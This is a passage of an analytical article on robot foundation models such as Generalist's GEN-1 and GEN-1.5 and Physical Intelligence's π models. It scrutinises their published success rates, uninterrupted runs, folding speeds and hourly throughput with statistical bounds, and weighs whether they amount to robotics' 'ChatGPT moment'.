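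Physical Intelligence reports in its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although it was trained on no recordings of those arms folding laundry. Its success rate matched that of expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, on their first try with the same arms. GEN-1 had no robot data before its hour of post-training. π0.7 folded the shirts without such an hour, but its training data included other robots folding shirts.

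An experiment with an air fryer shows what training on text can add. When the researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few failed attempts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers found only two of their own recordings of a robot with an air fryer, both showing the robot closing or moving the basket, and some from a public data set. They suspect that the rest of the model's knowledge came partly from the web. Half a million hours of handwork may well include air fryers, but a network that learns mainly by predicting movements is less likely to learn what people call them or what they are for.

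Generalist's results are strongest on reliability in a single repeated task, and Physical Intelligence's on following instructions for unfamiliar ones, which fits the route each company chose. GEN-1's success shows that a company can do without the image-and-text model, which many researchers would have doubted a few years ago. It doesn't show that training from scratch is better, because neither company describes a test that compares the two starting points using the same data, robot and task.

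### New hands and single demonstrations

Generalist has since tested the same base model with more hands and tools. Those it added to GEN-1 in July 2026 included tongs, five-fingered hands, a vegetable peeler, a power screwdriver and a whisk. By then the company's data set included about 9,000 variations of hands and tools, many of them modified versions of its standard gripper.

Training for the peeler took only two hours of human recordings. For a tape dispenser, Castellanos spent four minutes collecting about 50 perfect examples on the robot. It could then use the dispenser up to ten times in a row, far short of the runs of 200 boxes in April. The screwdriver task failed at first because she had not trained the model for long enough.

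The company measured how much each tool changed the network. If W₀ stands for the parameters before the extra training and ΔW for the change, the measure is

‖ΔW‖/‖W₀‖.

The change ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and was larger for the screwdriver than for the tongs. The part that processes sensor data changed far more for a whisk than for a peeler, probably because thin wires are hard to see. Engineers can use these differences to decide which recordings to collect next, but not to judge how well the robot uses a tool, since a large change can accompany either success or failure.

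GEN-1.5, which Generalist still listed as its newest model in early December 2026, needed only minutes or seconds of task data, rather than an hour. By August, it had been in pretraining for more than eight months. Generalist tested it in two ways on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, pulling zips and taking money out of a wallet.

The first way still changes the parameters, but only slightly. A training step computes how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter and then moves all of them a little in the helpful direction:

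W ← W − η∇L(W),

where η is the size of the step. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of such steps for a new task. GEN-1.5 took ten, on five minutes of data with about 50 demonstrations, and succeeded in 83% of attempts on average. Those ten steps changed its parameters by less than 0.15%. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave 66.5%.

The second way changes no parameters. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of images and movements in memory. The team inserts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, and the robot carries on as if it had just done the task itself. This worked in 59% of attempts. Generalist says it never trained the model for this and isn't sure why it works. One of its suggestions is that manual work is repetitive, like capping one bottle after another, so a network that predicts the next movement learns to recognize a cycle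 and continue it.

According to Li, Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on robot models at Google DeepMind, considers this the best result so far on a problem that roboticists have pursued for years. It is still far from production-line use, because a robot with a 59% success rate fails about two in five attempts, and these tasks last only seconds. Generalist also showed the robot chaining two demonstrations, first unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money. If each step independently succeeded 59% of the time, the full sequence would succeed about 35% of the time. The company describes skills learned this way as more brittle than those from further training, and proposes them as a starting point for that training.

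A single demonstration may be useful to a factory as a quick way to find out which tasks are worth the hour of robot data. An engineer could show the robot ten candidate tasks in a morning, see which ones it nearly manages and collect data only for those. The demonstration can also be recorded in a simulator. In one of Generalist's examples, a real robot performed a task after a simulated demonstration, although the model's pretraining had included no simulated data.

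## How reliable the robots were

Generalist reports how long the robots worked without intervention on each of the six tasks. For three of them, it also gives success rates for GEN-1, the November 2025 version of GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 that learned the task without pretraining.

| Task | Run without intervention | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing vacuum cleaners | Over 200 | 2% | 50% | 99% |
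| Folding boxes | Over 200 | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Kitting car parts | Over an hour | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Generalist's announcement says GEN-1 raises average success rates to 99% on tasks where earlier models achieve 64%. Those averages cover only the first three rows of the table, where earlier models scored 50%, 81% and 62% and GEN-1 scored 99% on each task. The post shows six long runs, so a reader could easily take 99% as the average for all six, but Generalist has published no rate for the shirts, the blocks or the car parts.

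The improvement is still large. On average, GEN-0 failed in 36 of every 100 attempts and GEN-1 in one. Some of that progress may have come before GEN-1. Generalist says in a note on the phone results that the GEN-0 model it took to the GTC conference in March already had "additional advances" over the November version, but it gives no success rate for that model.

Kitting is probably the longest of the six tasks, but its figure is the least informative because it gives only a duration, one hour, and not the number of kits. If each kit took two minutes, the robot filled about 30, far fewer than the number of boxes or vacuum cleaners in the other runs.

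### What an unbroken run can prove

As with the steps of a kit, the chances multiply. If a robot succeeds with probability p at each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a lower bound on the success rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

A robot less reliable than this would complete the run less than one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to Generalist's runs, assuming every attempt succeeded. The last column gives the chance that a robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete such a run.

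| Run | Lower bound on success rate | Chance of the run at a true 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 86 T-shirts | 96.6% | 42% |
| 100 phones | 97.0% | 37% |
| 200 boxes, or 200 vacuum cleaners | 98.5% | 13% |
| 1,800 blocks | 99.8% | About 1 in 72 million |

To establish 99% in this way, a robot needs 299 successes in a row. Only the block run is long enough, and blocks are the easiest of the six tasks. If each kit did take two minutes, the hour of kitting would show only that the success rate is at least about 90%. Some researchers use a stricter, two-sided version of the bound. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example in which 20 successes in 20 attempts show only that the rate is at least 83.2%. By that standard, establishing 99% takes 368 successes in a row.

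The runs also don't fit well with the published success rates. If GEN-1 succeeded at exactly 99% of attempts, its chance of getting through 200 boxes, 200 vacuum cleaners and 100 phones without a failure would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The true rates may be well above 99%, since Generalist says that several tasks exceed that figure. It is also possible that the company picked the runs from a larger number of attempts, or that some of the attempts in them failed.

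Picking a run afterwards makes a big difference. A robot that keeps folding boxes will sooner or later have a long lucky stretch. The average number of attempts before it completes its first streak of n successes is

(p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p).

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs to fold about 650 boxes on average to get 200 right in a row. At 97%, it needs about 14,700, which takes roughly two days of continuous folding at 12 seconds a box. If the team decided beforehand to film one run of 200, the result supports a success rate of at least 98.5%. But a robot with a 97% success rate could have produced the same run if the team filmed for two days and published the best stretch. Generalist doesn't explain how it chose the runs.

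It also doesn't explain why the runs ended. The team may have run out of shirts after the 86th. But if they stopped because the robot failed on the 87th, that failure should be counted, and the lower bound on the success rate falls from 96.6% to 94.7%.

Testers can avoid these problems by setting the length of the run in advance. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on another robot model, describes a test that typically lasts exactly one hour. Testers record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator has to stop it, and then the run resumes, so the result includes any period when the robot performs badly. A test without a fixed length can also be sound if testers set the stopping rule in advance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that lets testers stop as soon as the evidence reaches a chosen level, which reduced the number of trials by up to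 70% compared with standard fixed-size tests.

The assumption of independence also makes the bounds look firmer than they are. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Two hundred boxes from one delivery, folded under the same lamps, say less about next month's boxes than 200 from different deliveries would. Statisticians make a rough correction by replacing n with

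n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items in a batch and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. If the 200 boxes came in ten batches of 20 and ρ was 0.1, they would be worth about 69 independent attempts, and the lower bound would fall to about 96%.

### Longer runs and their failures

Robots had already achieved a 99% success rate over a long run before April 2026. A year earlier, the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics had reported that two arms controlled by its model DYNA-1 folded napkins for 24 hours. Pierce (2025) writes in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* that the robots took a napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. She reports that they folded more than 850 napkins, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than 700. Both give a success rate of 99.4%, and Pierce puts the speed at 60% of a person's.

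Dyna says nobody helped its robots during those 24 hours, but a success rate of 99.4% means they failed on about five of the 850 napkins. Generalist's runs "without intervention" may also include failed items, although Elite Robots calls two of the runs "flawless". If two of the 200 boxes were badly folded, the run's success rate would be exactly the published 99%, but the lower bound on that rate would drop from 98.5% to 96.9%.

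Dyna's run is stronger evidence despite its failures. Five failures in 850 attempts imply a success rate of at least 98.8%, slightly above the lower bound for 200 boxes folded without a failure. The run also lasted much longer. At Generalist's reported speeds, folding 200 boxes takes about 40 minutes and packing 100 phones takes about 26, not counting pauses between items.

The length of a run matters because some failures only show up late. A part that the robot drops in the first hour may block it in the third. According to SiliconANGLE, Dyna says that many models run into errors a few hours into a shift. Robotics & Automation News (2025) adds that such models often get into states from which they can't recover, and that even in single attempts their success rates on complex manual tasks level off at around 80%. A run of less than an hour is a weak test for late failures, but a better one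 than a series of separate attempts in which a person tidies the table each time.

Other companies had also shown robots working for hours before GEN-1. *TWIRL #2* describes Generalist's box folding as an attempt to replicate a four-hour video of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 doing the same task. Customers were already using Dyna's robots, which heise online says run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other service businesses.

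GEN-1's advance was reliability across varied tasks with little robot data for each. Generalist acknowledges that earlier general models had passed 90%, but says they depended on enormous collections of teleoperated examples. Dyna's run covered one task, while Generalist reports 99% on three quite different ones, each after about an hour of robot data. *TWIRL #2* says no other known model has the same range of control on simple dexterous tasks.

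### What is missing behind the percentages

Generalist doesn't say how many attempts it made to arrive at 99%. Suppose it was 100, with one failure. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)),

where n is the number of attempts, p̂ the observed success rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 99 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. At the lower end the robot fails more than five times as often as the headline suggests. With 990 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to between 98.2% and 99.5%.

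The percentages imply minimum numbers of attempts. If there was at least one failure, a result that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 attempts, because 65 successes out of 66 would round to 98%. The 2% for vacuum cleaners without pretraining requires about 40 attempts if the robot succeeded at least once. GEN-0's 81% on boxes requires at least 16. Even with only 16 attempts for GEN-0 and 67 for GEN-1, two equally reliable models would produce a gap this large in GEN-1's favour only about 2% of the time. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is therefore real on almost any assumption about the counts. It is much less certain whether GEN-1's true rate is 99% or 96%.

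Generalist doesn't define success either. It doesn't say whether a closed box with a crushed corner would count, or a phone in its case with a scratched screen. It also doesn't say whether the robot had a time limit, or how many times it could drop a washer and pick it up again before the attempt counted as a failure.

A robot's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In a press release about its newer model, DYNA-2, Dyna Robotics says that DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 both completed 99.9% of their tasks in one evaluation, but that DYNA-2's work passed the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so DYNA-1's was at most 65%, which means at least a third of the tasks it completed failed the quality standard. When Dyna deployed the models at a customer's site without first training them there, the pass rates were 87% for DYNA-2 and 46% for DYNA-1.

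Generalist lists among its limitations that "not all tasks that we have attempted are able to hit these rates". *TWIRL #2* asks how many missed, and whether the company reached 99% on nearly everything it tried, on half, or on one task in five. It also asks whether Generalist tried longer and more complex tasks, and whether those fell just short or failed badly. The answers matter to a potential customer, whose own task is probably not among the six. A new customer would have good odds if Generalist reached 99% on three of four tasks, but if it was three of thirty, GEN-1 would be that reliable on only a few tasks, and it would be hard to predict which.

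Selecting tasks by their scores also inflates the scores. Imagine a company that tries 20 tasks, with a true success rate of 97% on every one, and tests each task 100 times. The chance of at least 99 successes on a given task is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 19%.

About four of the 20 tasks would then score 99% or better by luck, and the company could truthfully publish those four. Retesting the chosen tasks would remove most of this effect. The long runs may have been such a retest, but only if Generalist recorded them after choosing the tasks and didn't publish only the best ones.

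Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful. At 12 seconds a box, a robot with a 99% success rate fails on about three boxes an hour. The company calls 99% "production-level", though that can only be true for some kinds of production.

All these figures also come from robots working at a table on one kind of product at a time. Performance can be far lower in unfamiliar places. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids made by the company Figure finished the whole task in 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The tasks and robots differ too much from Generalist's to rank the results, and 56% in unfamiliar homes may well be harder to achieve than 99% at a table. But a buyer shouldn't expect Generalist's robots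 to reach 99% in a home.

### How researchers test robots

Incomplete reporting is common in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report the number of attempts. Among the papers that gave a number of attempts for each reported rate, the most common number was ten. Generalist's 99% implies at least 67 attempts, which would be well above that, and the company has a stronger case than its post presents.

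Ten attempts are too few to measure a robot's success rate precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated test for robot models, puts the uncertainty with ten attempts at about 19 percentage points either way for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. With 100 attempts it shrinks to about six points, and the paper recommends at least that many for claims about a single task. Abuelsamen also arrives at 100 for tests on real robots. The Toyota Research Institute's team uses 50 per task and condition on real robots, by Abuelsamen's account, and warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

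*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report the starting conditions, the criteria for success, the number of runs and how the robot failed. Abuelsamen, who treats that paper as the field's reference, summarises its procedure. Researchers write down the criteria before the test, and somebody else scores the runs. They set up each scene to match a stored image, so that every model starts from the same arrangement. They also alternate between models within a session, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper doesn't favour one of them, and they don't tell the scorer which model is running.

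Generalist compared its GEN-0 robots blind in this way but doesn't say whether it did the same for GEN-1. Its August post on GEN-1.5 is slightly more informative. It gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% average and 9 for the 83%, but again omits the number of attempts.

Even 100 attempts are too few to reliably tell apart similar success rates near 99%. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per model, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same formula gives about 770 attempts per model to tell 97% from 99%, even though a robot with a 97% success rate fails three times as often as one with a 99% rate.

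At such high success rates, the precision of a test depends on the number of failures recorded. With k failures, the typical relative error in the measured failure rate is about 1/√k. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within a quarter of its value therefore takes about 16 failures, or 1,600 attempts. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds could make that many attempts in less than six hours. Generalist could publish such a test more easily than almost any academic laboratory.

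Counting only successes and failures also loses information. Abuelsamen cites an example in which researchers needed 80 attempts to tell two models apart by success alone, but only 18 when they scored how far each attempt got. For kitting, the score could be the share of parts placed in the right slots, which would also show a manufacturer which part causes trouble.

### Outside tests

By early December 2026, nobody outside Generalist appears to have published a measured success rate for GEN-1. That includes the early-access partners.

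Public rankings of robot models don't show how reliable GEN-1 is. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reviews three of them, and GEN-1 is not among the models it discusses. Nvidia's staff run one, RoboLab-120, entirely in simulation. Another, RoboArena, has volunteers compare pairs of models on a real arm, mostly at picking things up and putting them down. Some of the volunteer teams didn't finish the comparisons they took on, so the organisers now mark models with few results. The review concludes that it is still unclear which robot models are best. A ranking based on one arm picking up household objects would also be weak evidence of whether two arms can close a carton 200 times.

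PhAIL, which the company Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, is a better match. Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes it as a test on physical robots that measures units per hour and the average time between failures. The robots move objects from one bin to another, and the organisers record and publish each run. Testing box folding or phone packing the same way would resolve most of the questions about Generalist's runs, because viewers could count the failures themselves.

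Generalist's live demonstrations are the closest thing so far to a public check, because a crowd can see fumbles that might be cut from a video. At GTC in March 2026, a robot packed phones at the Universal Robots booth throughout opening hours. Generalist says it had no data from the exhibition hall. The robot, with two UR7e arms on a mobile base, was also new to the company. The Robot Report (2026) confirms that the companies put the demonstration together in a few days. But the robot ran GEN-0, and Generalist gave no success rate.

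The box-folding demonstration that Mitchell describes took place in June, after the GEN-1 release. At 12 seconds a box, an observer could have counted 300 attempts in an hour, three times as many as Abuelsamen recommends.

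## How fast the robots worked

Generalist has published times for two of the six tasks. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. GEN-1 packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, which implies that GEN-0 took about 43 seconds. GEN-1 was also 2.8 times as fast at folding boxes, and Generalist rounds both results up to "roughly ~3x the state of the art". For phones, though, Generalist compared GEN-1 only with its own earlier robot. *TWIRL #2* calls box folding the only direct comparison in the release, because another company's model had attempted exactly the same task.

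The box time covers only the period from the first folding touch to the finished fold, so it leaves out fetching the sheet and putting the box down. This makes the comparison fairer, since robots in different videos may fetch their sheets from different places. But 12.1 seconds is therefore not the cycle time, which runs from the start of one box to the start of the next. Generalist doesn't say whether 12.1 seconds is an average or a best time, or whether the robot reached its 99% success rate at that pace. A viewer could estimate the cycle time from the video of the 200-box run by multiplying its length by its playback speed and dividing by 200, provided the video has no cuts.

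### Why a faster replay fails

The motors of a robot that folds a box in 34 seconds can usually move much faster. But playing the same movements at 2.8 times the speed requires 2.8², or nearly eight, times as much force to start and stop each object.

Slow handling is forgiving because objects stop almost as soon as the gripper does. Engineers call such motion quasi-static. Suppose a gripper pushes a block across a table and then stops. The block slides on for a distance of

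v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. With μ = 0.3, a block moving at 10 cm a second slides another 1.7 mm, which hardly matters. At 28 cm a second it slides 13 mm, enough to miss a slot. Friction can change too, because surfaces that catch and release at low speed may slide smoothly at high speed.

Objects don't fall faster when a robot replays a person's movements at double speed. If the person drops a part 10 cm into a tray and pushes it flat as soon as it lands, the push comes after 0.14 seconds. In the replay, the push comes after 0.07 seconds, when the part has fallen only 2.5 cm.

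At higher speeds, the robot's camera images are also more blurred, and it has less time to correct errors. During an exposure of a hundredth of a second, an object moving at 28 cm a second travels 2.8 mm, so its image blurs by more than five times the half-millimetre clearance in the earlier phone example. The network may also not deliver new movements quickly enough. If it needs d seconds to produce a plan with n usable movements, each movement must last at least d/n seconds, or the robot has to wait for the next plan. For example, a network that takes 0.2 seconds to produce ten movements can supply one every 20 milliseconds. If the recordings contain one every 50 milliseconds, the robot can't exceed 2.5 times the recorded speed, even with stronger motors.

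These problems reinforce each other. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, explain that a faster arm lags further behind its commands, so the cameras show the network situations that were not in its training data. Its next plan may then contradict the previous one, making the arm jerk. When the researchers set robots to run at five times the demonstrated speed, with no other changes, folding cloth and stacking cups each succeeded in only one of ten attempts. The successful attempts were only about twice as fast as the demonstrations. Wiping a board, which needs less precision, still worked nine times out of ten.

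The team then gave the arms a more accurate controller, made them slow down for delicate steps and scheduled movements around the network's delay. With these changes, real robots worked up to 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations. But cloth folding succeeded in only three of ten attempts, up from one, and with so few attempts the improvement could be luck. GEN-1's reported threefold speed-up with 99% success is much better, though it was on different tasks and with far more pretraining.

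### How a robot can outpace its teachers

People work slowly when they steer robots, so robots could perform the tasks much faster than in the demonstrations. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ALOHA, a widely used teleoperation system. Cutting a piece of tape and sticking it to a box takes over 15 seconds, and putting a Velcro shoe on a foot takes over 22. People can do either task with their own hands in under five seconds.

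Much of the lost time is in movements that need little care, such as carrying an object through empty air, so one remedy is to speed up only those. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) finds them by training a network on the original recordings and checking how much its predicted movements vary at each moment. The predictions agree closely when only a narrow range of movements will work, such as when a part has to enter a slot. Where they vary widely, the exact movement probably matters less, and the recording can run faster. Robots trained on the shortened recordings worked up to three times as fast without completing fewer tasks.

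Yuan and colleagues instead let the robot find the right speeds by trial and error. One network chooses the movements, and a second chooses how fast to carry them out. The second network is rewarded for speed and for finishing the task. When the robot poured almonds, it moved quickly to open the container and pick up the can, slowed down to pour, and then sped up again. The whole task took 200 time steps instead of 500. In another task, the robot learned to slow down to catch the tag of a swinging tea bag. Across six tasks, the speed-up was more than 2.4 times, but it made the real robots, which had not finished learning, somewhat less reliable.

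Both methods change only the timing of the demonstrated path. A robot can save more time by learning a better path. In March 2026, two weeks before the GEN-1 release, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described robots that practised only the most delicate stage of a task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. A small network learned to adjust the movements that a larger model generated. After 15 minutes of robot data, the median insertion took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for human teleoperators and 228 for the larger model alone. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

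Earlier models had also worked faster than their demonstrations, but Generalist says GEN-1 did so over a complete box fold with many contacts. Besides practice and faster computation, Generalist credits pretraining on data from people who handled other objects at natural speed. This is plausible, because a network trained on fast motion, such as cards flicking and parts sliding, is less likely to encounter something unfamiliar when the robot speeds up. Generalist doesn't say how fast the box demonstrations were, so nobody outside the company can tell how much faster GEN-1 was.

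### π∗0.6 and the other box

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a more detailed account of learning through practice, with a model called π∗0.6. The asterisk distinguishes it from π0.6, which had learned only by imitation. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the training method Recap.

The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by teleoperation when the robot goes wrong, and shows it how to recover. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate from the camera images how many time steps remain before the robot succeeds. The researchers use it to judge each stretch of movement:

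saving = (estimated steps left before) − (estimated steps left after) − (steps used).

If the estimate falls from 500 steps to 420 while the robot uses 50, the movement saved 30 steps, whereas a fall to only 480 means it wasted 30. The researchers label each movement "positive" or "negative", depending on whether the saving exceeds a threshold for that task, and train the model on all of them. When the robot is working, they instruct the model to produce positive movements. Because the value function counts time, the robot learns to be faster as well as more reliable.

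In each round of box-folding practice, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes it finished per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and about 90% of the time at labelling it, with a ten-minute limit for the whole job. Most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

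The task with the ten-minute allowance involved much more than the 12-second fold. The robot had to pick up a flat sheet, fold it, attach a label and find a place for the box in a crate. *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, mentions that some sheets stuck together, so the robot picked up several and had to put the extras back. The robot also sometimes had to refold a box after a mistake.

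The scale on the company's chart of box throughput ends at 16 successes an hour, so each finished box took at least 225 seconds on average. The announcement also describes an uninterrupted run of 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. If the four-hour video that *TWIRL #2* mentions shows this run, the robot took about four minutes a box, which fits the chart.

According to Generalist, π∗0.6 spent roughly 34 of those seconds on the fold itself. Cutting that to 12 would save 22 of the 225 seconds, or about 10%, unless the robot also became faster at everything else. The comparison is also weakened by the factory's box, which was "comparable but distinct"; a stiffer sheet or an extra flap could easily add several seconds. GEN-1 was also faster than π0, which folded the identical box, but π0 was an older model that had learned only from demonstrations and hadn't practised for speed.

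### Faster results since April

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a faster time for the same box. Other robots have become faster at other jobs. Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) reports that in September the company XYZ cut the time its robot takes to fold clothes from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate at the higher speed. Generalist has given no time for folding T-shirts, so the two robots' laundry speeds can't be compared.

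### From seconds to boxes per hour

A robot that takes 12.1 seconds per fold can complete at most 297 folds an hour, so a 1% failure rate means about three failures an hour. At the same failure rate, a robot that takes 34 seconds per fold fails about once an hour. The faster robot would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time to need help no more often than the slower one. At 15.5 seconds per phone, a robot can make at most 232 packing attempts an hour, and a 1% failure rate means two or three failures.

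The earlier formula for folded shirts per hour, 3,600p/t, needs two more terms to cover the work that the clock leaves out:

Q = 3,600p/(t + m + (1 − p)s).

As before, p is the success rate and t is the folding time. We add m, the time to fetch each sheet and put the box down, and s, the time the robot stands still after a failure, both in seconds. In the table below, the success rate is 99% for both robots, and the values of m and s are assumptions.

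| What the hour includes | Good boxes, 12.1-second fold | Good boxes, 34-second fold |
|---|---|---|
| Folding only | 295 | 105 |
| Folding, plus 5 seconds to fetch and place each box | 208 | 91 |
| The same, plus 30 seconds to clear each failure | 205 | 91 |
| The same, but each failure stops the robot for 5 minutes | 177 | 85 |

Fetching flat sheets and placing finished boxes reduce output more than failures do, and they shrink the faster robot's lead from 2.8 times to 2.3. A second robot could do both jobs and recover most of the lost output, but it would add to the cost. Failures reduce output more when nobody is nearby. With a 97% success rate and a five-minute stop after each failure, output would fall to about 134 boxes an hour, less than half the rate calculated from folding time alone. Even at its best, the robot is far slower than a case erector.

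These losses raise the cost per unit in the earlier example, in which a robot handled 300 units an hour at a running cost of 6 cents each. At 205 boxes an hour, each box costs nearly 9 cents. At 177, each costs just over 10 cents, slightly more than the worker's cost per unit in that example.

Few companies publish output for a complete packing job. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that in February 2026 π0.6 packaged 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Physical Intelligence describes the work as packing online orders, with many kinds of items and soft packaging. This differs from folding one kind of box, but an hourly count of finished items is more useful to a warehouse manager than the time for a single fold.

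### Compared with a person

Generalist gives no rate for people folding this box by hand, and there seems to be no reliable published one. The two ALOHA tasks, which involved tape and shoes, allow a very rough guess. People did them at least three to four times as fast by hand as by teleoperation. If the 34-second fold reflects the pace of teleoperated demonstrations and the same ratio applies, a person would need at most 8 to 11 seconds, and GEN-1 would be slightly slower than a person. However, the ALOHA tasks are weak evidence about folding cardboard, and a practised packer might be much faster. Generalist could settle the question by having someone fold the same boxes beside the robot for an hour, with both fetching their own sheets.

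## Whether this was robotics' "ChatGPT moment"

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. People in robotics have since used "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point when robots spread as suddenly. AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), a Reuters story, describes such a moment as a software breakthrough that could turn frontier technology into products for a much wider range of customers.

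Generalist compares its models with GPT-3, while headlines mention ChatGPT, and much of the confusion about GEN-1 comes from mixing up the two. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, in 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT, and at first gave access only to developers from a waiting list. Researchers admired GPT-3 because it could attempt a new writing task after reading a few examples, but most of the public had never heard of it.

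A "ChatGPT moment" can mean a jump in capability, one model that does many jobs, open access, or rapid adoption. People remember ChatGPT mainly for the access and adoption. GEN-1 brought a jump in capability and, in part, one model for many jobs. It didn't bring open access, and there is no public evidence of rapid adoption. So April 2026 was not robotics' ChatGPT moment in the usual sense, though the comparison with GPT-3 is more reasonable.

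### Who used the phrase

In January 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, that robotics' ChatGPT moment was "around the corner". At the next year's show, Fortune reports, an Nvidia press release quoted him as saying that it "is here", but in his keynote he said "nearly here". Nvidia sells chips and software to robot developers and has invested in Generalist, so Huang has a commercial interest in an early date.

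Forbes applied the phrase to Generalist on the day GEN-1 came out. Its headline described the company as "betting" that its gloves would bring the moment about, and the article reported that Florence thinks robotics is nearing it. Forbes did not report that it had arrived. The phrase is the reporter's; in the sentence Forbes quotes directly, Florence compares the state of robotics with the time when people first asked GPT-3 for a completely new limerick. Generalist AI's announcement, *GEN-1*, also makes the comparison with GPT-3 but doesn't use the phrase "ChatGPT moment".

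Other reporters chose different angles. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) led with the success rate, and The Robot Report attributed the main figures to the company, using phrases such as "Generalist claimed".

Elite Robots, a supplier, made the boldest claim. In a sentence promoting its own arms, the company's July press release described robotics' ChatGPT moment as something that "arrives". Generalist's investors have mostly used GPT-3 as the comparison instead. In *Ep 161* of his podcast, Lonsdale, whose firm 8VC joined Generalist's June funding round, talks with Florence about robotics' "GPT-3 moment". According to the episode's description, GEN-1.5 learned to fold laundry in seconds, but Generalist does not mention laundry among the short tasks the model learned from one demonstration.

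A headline also reworded a forecast from Spirit AI, a Chinese company that develops software for robots. Its chief scientist, Gao Yang, told Reuters that he expected to reach "the GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, meaning that a person could speak to a robot and it would attempt the task with a series of reasonable actions. AsiaOne called this a "ChatGPT-style breakthrough" in its headline.

### The comparison with GPT-3

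In April, Generalist based its comparison on commercial usefulness. GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, could do many language tasks but had limited use in products. GPT-3 was good enough for a few commercial uses, such as writing advertisements. Generalist likens GEN-0 to GPT-2 and GEN-1 to GPT-3, and expects each new generation to master a set of harder tasks.

Barry made the same argument more cautiously to Automated. He said GPT-3 offered "glimpses of commercial viability" and GEN-1 is starting to do the same, but added that "99% is not 99.99%". At 300 boxes an hour, a 99.99% success rate would mean one failure about every 33 hours instead of three an hour, so a worker could look after many more robots.

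But GPT-3 could be useful at a much lower success rate than a robot can. A copywriter can ask for ten slogans and throw away nine. If each attempt is usable with probability p, the chance of getting at least one usable result from k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a language model has an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%. A robot that packs phones can't offer a person ten packed versions of each phone to choose from, and a bad attempt may scratch the screen. GEN-1 therefore had to be far more reliable than GPT-3 to be similarly useful. That makes its 99% success rate more impressive, but also means that robots may take longer than language models to move from a few paid uses to many.

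The analogy is also weak because GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data and a round of training for every task. Engineers already knew how to retrain language models for each new task before GPT-3. GPT-3 was exciting because it could often work from examples in the prompt instead. In this respect, GEN-1 resembles the earlier language models.

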